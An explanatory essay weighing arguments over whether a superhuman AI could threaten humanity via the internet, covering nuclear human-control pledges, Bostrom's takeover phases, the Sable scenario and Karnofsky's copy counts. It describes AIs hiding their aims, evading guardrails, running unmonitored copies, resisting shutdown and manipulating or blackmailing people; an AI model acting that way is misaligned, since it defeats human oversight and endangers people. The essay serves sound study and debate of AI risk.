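# Whether a superhuman AI could threaten humanity through the internet without being given weapons

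## The question and the ideas it depends on

A common intuition is that a computer program can do grave harm only if somebody puts it in charge of something dangerous, such as a missile or a power grid. On this view, an AI without such control would be harmless however clever it became, because it can produce only words and code. The opposing argument, which is almost as old as the computer, is that a sufficiently capable system could gain power for itself through the computers, money and people it reaches over the internet. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that the dispute grew more heated in 2026 after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons.

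### The promise to keep humans in control

Governments have followed the intuition most closely in their statements about nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons tends to start from an algorithm that decides by itself to launch. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow that scenario.

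Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the United States and China had never made this statement together before. France and Britain have affirmed a similar policy.

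A year later the UN General Assembly demanded human control in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution covers all of nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems will never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. This was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, France and Britain among the opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, pointed out that every nuclear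 weapons state either opposed it or abstained. Three of the governments that voted against it have endorsed human control in their own statements.

In September 2026, before a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Trump to secure a Chinese commitment on launch decisions. They wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," as quoted in The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). At the summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents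 would qualify.

The broadest statement so far came in November 2026, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but the account is Bessent's, from a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Perry World House concluded the same month that governments still have not formally committed to renouncing AI that launches nuclear weapons.

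These are all promises about what people will do. They restrain an official who might hand a launch decision to a machine, but they would do little to stop a system that broke into a command network or misled the officials who make the final decision. People who work on nuclear policy know this. The preamble to resolution 80/23 mentions intrusion and distortions in the information leaders use to make decisions. According to the Arms Control Association, experts including former military officials have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a case in which an AI interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide what has happened.

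### Terms, and three ways to reach a machine

A superhuman AI, also called a "superintelligence", is an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The second term is ambiguous in 2026 because, as Berkowitz reported, the White House says the United States and China have agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence". When Bessent talks about "SI", he means all AI, including today's chatbots.

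The definition concerns only intellectual ability and does not require consciousness, malice or a robot body. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* illustrates this with the Terminator, the killing machine from the films, which has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the one trait the essay presents as worth worrying about.

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop so that it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. It receives a task, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or someone stops it. Networked systems are the computers and machines that can be reached over the internet, directly or through other computers. They include a lot of physical equipment, since computers often control pumps, factory lines and laboratory instruments.

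A handoff is a deliberate human decision to put an AI in charge of something. The intuition at the start of this section amounts to the claim that danger requires a handoff. To judge that claim one has to know how an AI came to reach a given machine, and there are three possibilities:

- Someone grants access. A company gives an agent a login to its email or its cloud account because the agent needs it for its work.
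- Someone leaves access open by neglect. Nobody decided that the agent should reach the machine, but nobody closed it off either.
- The system takes access. It gets past a barrier that people put there to keep it, or anyone else, out.

Granted access is a broader category than handoff. A firm that lets an agent read its email has not put the agent in charge, although the permission may let the agent do more than the firm realised. The boundary between neglect and taking is also blurry. If an agent gets past a weak security measure, two honest investigators could disagree about which category applies. If an agent tricks an employee into giving it a password, the employee has formally granted access, but the case counts as taking because the employee would have refused had they known the truth. The pledges on nuclear weapons deal with access that governments grant. They do not prevent neglect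 or taking, which are computer security problems, because a pledge does not make a network harder to enter.

### What "threaten humanity" can mean

Writers use "threaten humanity" to mean at least three different outcomes, and an argument that supports one can be far too weak to support another.

Extinction means that every human being dies. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, with or without mass death. An analogy from The Conversation illustrates this. Chimpanzees survive, but the survival of many species now depends on human decisions about preserving them rather than on their own efforts. A large but recoverable catastrophe might kill very many people, or wreck an economy for years, and still leave survivors with working institutions who could rebuild and take precautions against a repeat.

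An AI would need different abilities to cause each outcome. It might need to act only once to cause a recoverable catastrophe, even if people switched it off the following week. Disempowerment has to last, so the AI would have to withstand every later attempt to remove it. To cause extinction, it would have to reach people who live far from any network, and to keep running afterwards it would also need a way to operate power stations and chip factories without human workers. A blackout caused by an AI would therefore be strong evidence that an AI could cause a recoverable catastrophe, but rather weak evidence that one could cause extinction.

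### Could and would

Whether a superhuman AI could threaten humanity through the internet depends on its capacity to gain power over networks if it tried. Whether it would try is a separate question about motive. A locksmith, for example, could burgle most of the houses in the street but doesn't. The Conversation acknowledges that an extremely powerful AI, likewise, need not be dangerous. The worrying case is usually called a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The motive could also come from a malicious person whom the system faithfully obeys.

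Many authors nonetheless expect the motive to arise from ordinary goals. A system working over time on a goal such as filtering spam or proving theorems will usually get further with more money and more compute (the processing power needed to train or run an AI model), and it will get no further once someone turns it off. Resources and continued operation are called instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving many other goals. In a toy model, shutdown leads to one final state of the world, staying on lets the system choose among *n* other states, and the system's goal ranks all *n* + 1 states at random. Shutdown then ranks first with probability 1/(*n* + 1), or one in ten if there are nine alternatives. Money and compute add alternatives, which makes shutdown even less likely to rank first. The Conversation adds that such a system would have reason to hide its aims while it was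 weak, because people who understood them would turn it off.

The random ranking is the doubtful step, because developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to stop on request, and a system whose goal is to finish a small task by noon and then stop gains nothing from surviving until evening. The calculation also assumes a planner that compares whole futures and picks the best, and high ability at intellectual work may not require one. Defenders of the argument answer that instructions leave out most of what people want. The essay's example is an intelligent spam filter that ends spam by shutting down the entire internet. How far training closes that gap is an empirical question that neither the toy calculation nor the spam filter example can settle.

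### The argument in three premises

The claim that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity without a handoff comes down to three premises about capacity:

1. The system can reach computers that nobody assigned to it.
2. The system can stay in operation, even when people try to stop it.
3. The system can turn digital control, and influence over people, into physical power.

The argument depends on all of them. A system that breaks into a thousand computers but loses access to them all within days has caused only an expensive incident. A system that runs undisturbed for years but can only move data still lacks hard power, the ability to compel others by physical force.

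The premises are not independent, though. The probability that all three hold is the chance of reaching the computers, times the chance of staying in operation *given* that reach, times the chance of gaining physical power *given* both. Reaching many computers makes it easier to survive the loss of any one of them, and a system that lasts for years has longer to earn money and recruit help. Multiplying estimates made for each premise in isolation will therefore probably give too low a figure, but assuming that success at the first guarantees the rest will give one that is too high.

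There is also more than one way to satisfy the premises. The Conversation lists several routes from intelligence to power: getting rich by predicting the stock market, advising and manipulating people one at a time, running economies so well that everyone comes to depend on the AI, and hacking most of the world's computers. Only hacking clearly requires the AI to take access it wasn't given. An AI that became powerful through dependence would hardly need the first premise, because people would give it access themselves, one useful service after another. Two of the points on which the main views disagree are whether to call that a handoff and whether the third premise holds at all.

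### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that he expected machines to take control at some stage. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* He added that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a people who destroyed their machines for fear of what the machines might become. He did not explain how machines would take control, and computer networks did not yet exist.

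Later authors explained parts of the mechanism. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all such work could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge considered whether such a machine could be confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do, and suggested that the prisoners would eventually give their captors helpful advice that happened to set the prisoners free.

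In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, played a confined AI in two typed conversations, and both times the person guarding him agreed to let him out. He kept the transcripts private, and a role-play between two people is weak evidence about machines, but it shifted attention from the technical barriers around an AI to the people who can remove them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the case for instrumental goals in *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a scenario in which a system takes over after starting with little more than its intelligence and an internet connection.

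For most of this history, people debating the question had no real events to draw on. That changed in July 2026 with an incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The sides disagree about how much the incident shows.

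## The view that a network connection is enough for a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares formed their views before the Hugging Face incident, and they reason mainly from what intelligence has done for humans. Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay called *Superintelligence* that humans owe their dominance to their brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. His 2014 book of the same title compares humanity's position under smarter machines to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, even though nobody gave humans that power.

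Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a parable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) quotes at length. Gods compete by sponsoring families of species, and the god of the hominids announces that it has nearly won. The other gods object that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god can't see how a hominid's metabolism would produce the rocket fuel to reach the Moon. These gods judge a species by what its body can do and overlook that intelligence lets it make tools. On this view, a superintelligence could start with only a network connection and use it to gain other capabilities, roughly as early humans started with bare hands and made tools.

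The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the inference. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to one of Bostrom's chapters, he pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The guide also raises the possibility that the decisive human ability was passing on knowledge, more than general intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but few of our powers. This weakens the gorilla comparison as evidence about raw intelligence, but it may not be very reassuring, because an AI starts with a large share of what people have written down.

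### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom divided the ability to gain power into separate skills, which he called cognitive superpowers:

- Intelligence amplification lets the system improve its own intelligence.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation wins it human support and helps it escape control.
- Hacking brings it hardware, money and infrastructure.
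- Technology research gives it military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity earns the money to pay for everything else.

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a much higher bar than beating the best individual humans. An AI that was better at hacking than any human would still not have a hacking superpower if the world's security staff, working together with their own AI tools, could match it.

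The definition therefore contains much of the conclusion, since a system that can out-strategise all of civilisation will presumably get its way. Critics make a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding with acting. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single scale. A system could be intelligent in either of these two senses and still be bad at steering the world.

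Bostrom argues that a system could become capable enough because one strong skill can produce the others. An AI that is very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks. *Superintelligence 8* describes other routes. An AI could get human researchers to improve it through extraordinary persuasion, or through ordinary persuasion and a lot of money, which it could get by hacking or running a business. The AI would need only one exceptional skill to start with, so the argument is much harder to rebut than a list of six requirements would suggest.

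But each conversion takes time, and somebody may notice it. Readers of the guide discussed an AI that only traded shares, but did it well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. One replied that people would shut the stock markets permanently before they tolerated such dominance.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion, and develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret, behaving cooperatively while it makes a long-term plan and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. The scenario depends mostly on the intelligence explosion. If self-improvement went slowly, or if rival developers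 kept pace, the AI would begin its secret preparations with abilities well short of superpowers and would have to hide for much longer.

### From a connection to the physical world

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. Their argument is about AI systems that do not yet exist and would be "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They expect such a system to kill everyone, even if it hates no one. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends.

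*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, says that an AI on the internet can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) described the "fingers or tentacles" of a superintelligence as any electronic device or process within reach, from laboratory equipment to the global economy.

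People are probably the most important of these channels, because they already have hands, keys and bank accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. Those bosses, however, had members who already knew and feared them before they went to prison. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering chatbot model, after OpenAI withdrew it. Their reaction shows how attached people can become to software even when it isn't trying to recruit supporters, though asking a company to restore a product is very different from helping an AI against other people.

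The AI could also use robots, either by taking them over or because companies put it in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a handoff is likely, but the argument does not depend on it.

*Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that an AI would not need a civilisation of its own before it could threaten ours, because developers can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as they have, and an escaped AI could rely on human infrastructure for as long as necessary. It would use existing computers and factories to build better ones until it no longer needed people. By then its own technology could do the work of any existing weapon, so it would never have to steal one.

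### The story of Sable

Three chapters of the book follow an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safety guardrails and secretly runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves. It then covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

*Resources for Part II* states, "The scenario we describe in Part II isn't a prediction." Every added detail makes that exact path less likely. For example, ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. The text claims that a great many other paths lead to the same end, so the outcome is easier to predict than the route. This form of argument is legitimate, but it works best when the paths can fail separately. The paths here share several assumptions, including that the AI successfully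 hides its aims and that nobody stops it in time. If one of those assumptions is wrong, most of the paths fail.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the slow, comprehensible version of the expansion as a deliberate choice. Kraus objects that the world around Sable hardly reacts. Its developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He thinks ordinary precautions, such as tighter security at AI companies and laboratories or cheap AI models that monitor more capable ones, would make many of Sable's steps harder. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* answers "We can hope so", provided that humanity uses the time to change course.

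### Predicting the winner without the moves

People often use chess to explain the claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the route. It is easy to predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat an amateur, but nobody can predict which moves it will play, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish.

Chess players can use Elo ratings to estimate their chances against a stronger opponent. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), so every 400 points make the odds about ten times worse. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimated a personal rating of about 1,100, against 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. The gap of 2,449 points gives titotal a chance of roughly 1 in 1.3 million. The calculation depends on ratings from huge numbers of past games,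 and there is no record of past contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

titotal then removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it again:

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| The queen | 30% | about 90% |

In chess, an amateur with an extra queen beats a far stronger player fairly easily, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces until little remains except the advantage. titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it would face the world's combined militaries while still depending on humans for electricity and servers.

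At rook odds, titotal needed about 50 games to win one, even though a rook is usually counted as five points and two bishops as six. The extra rook starts in a corner and comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had usually worn away the lead. Armies and power stations might be similar, because they count for little in a conflict that their owners haven't noticed. One reader replied to titotal that a superintelligence would not let people find out about the conflict until it had guaranteed its victory.

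The real world also lacks the fixed rules and full information of chess, and titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But luck matters more in the real world than in chess, which has almost none. In a LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one participant argued that under great uncertainty an intelligence advantage matters only "on average over a very long time", and might not decide a single struggle for world domination.

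Suppose the side with better judgement wins 55% of contests. Over 101 independent contests, it would win the majority about 84% of the time. An AI's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether it can fail without anyone noticing. If people would shut it down after one failed attempt, it gets only one contest, with a 55% chance of winning.

Chess also has only two players, whereas Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appeared, and that some could help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either. The chess analogy supports expecting the much more intelligent side to win when resources are roughly equal, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage intelligence could overcome outside chess.

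### Slow experiments and unpredictable systems

The main objection is that extra intelligence yields less than advocates of this view suppose. One reason is that gaining knowledge often requires experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. Likewise, if experiments take up a tenth of a research project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster, and if they take up half, at most twice as fast.

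They reply that a clever researcher would look for ways to shorten the wait. A superintelligence could find the answer in existing data, replace some tests with simulations, run many tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They point out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, well before it was tested during the solar eclipse of 1919. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists kept removing bottlenecks.

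These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from them. Einstein could use Mercury because astronomers had already measured its orbit carefully, and a simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it. The genome project took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may limit an AI's speed, but expect the limit to be much weaker than it seems. Kraus allows for very large speed-ups but still doubts that an AI could easily develop microscopic self-replicating factories, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

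Some systems are hard to predict even with excellent data. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence has diminishing returns in such systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Noah Smith's economics newsletter Noahpinion, make a related claim about human affairs. They think trained people already perform close to the limit in many areas, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting events such as elections.

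In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala examined research on human expertise and concluded instead that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, despite real limits to prediction. An AI might also need to predict less. If it were patient and had many copies, it could prepare for several outcomes, much as a household keeps candles without knowing when the next power cut will come.

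The objection seems much stronger against some of Bostrom's superpowers than others. A hacker learns within seconds whether a program works, so hacking can improve through rapid trial and error. Strategy and mass persuasion depend on how millions of people will react to events and to one another, so even far better thinking might not help much.

### "Magic" technology

Critics also say the scenarios depend on inventions that may be impossible. Yudkowsky has written about "diamondoid bacteria", hypothetical microscopic machines built from diamond-like material. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Torres, who defended the superintelligence argument in 2017, has since called the idea "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

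Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* by pointing to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins. Ribosomes ultimately build everything from bacteria to porcupines, so tiny general-purpose factories are physically possible. But their existence doesn't show how quickly anyone could design a new kind, so the question about experiments remains.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) argues instead that an AI that was a good strategist would not need magic, because fairly straightforward advances in existing kinds of weapons and robots would be enough. The essay compares this to the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated the Aztecs by using a few large advantages in normal ways. Its title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment while showing technicians false information.

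In the essay's scenario, though, people install most of the machines themselves, because robots are profitable and armies fear falling behind. One reader replied that this "concedes the entire argument" for regulating how people use AI rather than how intelligent it is. The reader has a point, because an AI that relies on ordinary means must control many robots and weapons, and the easiest way to get them is for people to hand them over. An AI that invents its own means doesn't need people to do this, but it has to get through the slow experiments first. Yudkowsky and Soares need a route that avoids both problems, and hacking into existing machines is the most obvious candidate.

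### After the results of 2026

Several results from 2026 make it hard to argue that machines will stall at the level of talented humans in every field. Noahpinion reports that an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had been open for 87 years, and that AI resolved an open question in quantum cryptography around the same time. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

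The Riemann hypothesis also appears in the story of Sable, which could have proved it but held back to avoid attention, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version. Real AI has now reached that level of mathematics without taking over. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who did not offer the story as a forecast and gave Sable hidden aims as well as mathematical talent. It does show that a system can be extraordinary at mathematics without the other abilities in the story. Mathematics is also the field where the sceptics' objections apply least, since a proof requires neither a laboratory nor a guess about how a crowd will react.

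Noahpinion finds that the world has changed little despite all this, with employment largely undisturbed and productivity growth decent but not amazing. One explanation is friction, such as slow institutions and rules. François Chollet, a researcher who measures AI capabilities, offers another. He compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement makes little difference. A hostile AI could ignore some of the rules that slow down a law-abiding company, but it could not get past a limit on what intelligence can achieve. The economic figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

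Some knowledge may also be impossible to get through a network connection. Noahpinion's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on countless small techniques spread among its employees. Nobody has written them all down, so a hacker could not steal them. AI might learn such techniques from cameras and sensors in the factory, but the factory's owners would probably have to install them first. With enough computers, though, one AI can run as a great many copies, which would be an advantage even if no copy were much more intelligent than a talented person.

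## The view that large numbers of human-level AIs would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI never becomes much more capable than people, so each copy can do only what a person working remotely from a computer could do. He argues that enough of these copies, if they coordinated against humanity, could still kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside the question of why they might want to.

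In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that the whole case for extreme concern works without any AI smarter than a human. This argument avoids most of the objections to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which are about how much one mind gains from extra intelligence, but it still faces the problem of slow experiments. A hundred million researchers wait as long for a single experiment as one does, and they can run many at once only if they have the laboratories.

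Karnofsky is also less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die, because leaving people a decent life on Earth might require very little from victorious AIs. His argument therefore supports the claim that AIs could disempower humanity more directly than the claim that they would cause its extinction.

### Counting the copies

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's report estimating how much compute a human-level AI would need. He assumes in his footnotes that training the AI takes 10^30 operations (single calculations on a chip) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.

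Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. If a copy costs more to run, the number falls in proportion:

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year | Share of the world's 5 billion working-age people |
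|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Karnofsky's figure) | about 320 million | 6% |
| 10^15 (ten times more) | about 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^16 (a hundred times more) | about 3.2 million | 0.06% |

The middle row uses the central estimate in Cotra's report of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. Karnofsky chose a lower estimate to fit a future in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. He notes that using the report's central estimates for both training and running would give even more copies, but later. In the bottom row, there are about as many AIs as members of the US armed forces, and they would have to rely on skill or surprise, at least at first.

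The estimated number of copies also depends on the training figure. If a better method trained the same AI with 10^29 operations, the same calculation would give only a tenth as many copies. Karnofsky also counts one copy as one skilled worker. That ignores the uneven abilities of real models, but it also ignores working hours. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000.

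The argument also assumes that the developer can pay for the same amount of compute again after training. A reader of Cold Takes on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would happen if training used 99% of the budget. Karnofsky replied that a developer with a transformative AI could probably raise at least the same sum again, and that cheaper compute would soon let someone afford both rounds. This seems right for such a valuable product. Another reader pointed out that an AI that kept learning while it worked might cost far more to run than today's models.

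Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on each one, and he thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

### What a large developer could run

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do. They put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one) and divided this by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. People think the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens a day, which would give 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would give only 2.4 to 24 million.

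The second method suggests that an AI may have to "think" 3 to 33 times as much as a person to get the same result. The lower rows of the table show this kind of extra computation. A third method, dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only 100,000 workers. The 90% interval around the 7 million runs from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The number has probably grown since. Denain and his co-authors assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million by the end of 2025, with roughly half used for running models. At the same compute per worker, that half could run about 13 million workers, and all of the chips together could run about 25 million. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and another quadrupling in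 2026 would raise those numbers to about 50 million and 100 million.

Billions of workers would take much more hardware. At the same rate, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could run about 230 million, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of those chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

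Copies can also think faster than people do. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The projection is part of a scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly.

### A hostile population that has only the internet

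To show why these numbers should worry people, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act only through the internet. They have no soldiers here, but they can earn money, hire people and break into computers. Most of us would presumably be alarmed without knowing exactly what they planned to do, and Karnofsky thinks a similar population of AIs should alarm us just as much.

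The comparison leaves out that AIs run on servers that humans own and could switch off, which nobody on Earth could do to the people on the other planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population to overcome it, for example by getting human allies to rent servers and property for them. In his main scenario, people create most of the AIs themselves because the AIs are profitable. If people were more cautious and ran only a few, he thinks one escaped copy could multiply on spare computers with little competition.

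Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar population as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that if this country chose to take over the world, it would have "a fairly good shot" at it.

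Amodei's argument assumes more than Karnofsky's, since the AIs he describes are numerous and also surpass the best humans. He also expects them to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the claim that such AIs would inevitably turn hostile. The two men's views are not independent, because Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

### Bodies, rivals and warning signs

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, by saying that AIs could act through people and machines. Amodei adds that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. That is true of ordinary business, where contracts, wages and courts sustain the arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about whether people would join an unseen employer in a fight against their own governments.

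Others expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, as rival countries sometimes do. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new weapons. But he doesn't think the objection works if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate against us, because then the only balance that matters is between AIs and humans. Amodei replies that developers use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that most systems may come from a handful of base models. He adds that a few hostile AIs might win if attacking turned out to be much easier than defending.

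In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky also describes a hopeful scenario in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and restrain them, much as law-abiding people restrain criminals today. So he accepts that large numbers of AIs could protect people as well as threaten them, provided that most of the AIs are safe.

Some people hope that even if all the AIs are hostile, humans could manage by playing them off against one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects this hope. A common argument against it is that AIs could come to trust each other by inspecting each other's code, which people cannot do with one another.

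The third objection is that people would see warning signs and act. Karnofsky answers with an analogy to revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader of the Cold Takes essay argued that, by the same analogy, people could also start fighting the AIs quickly, and nearly everyone would have a reason to join in. But the reader conceded that humanity has a patchy record of coordinating on global problems.

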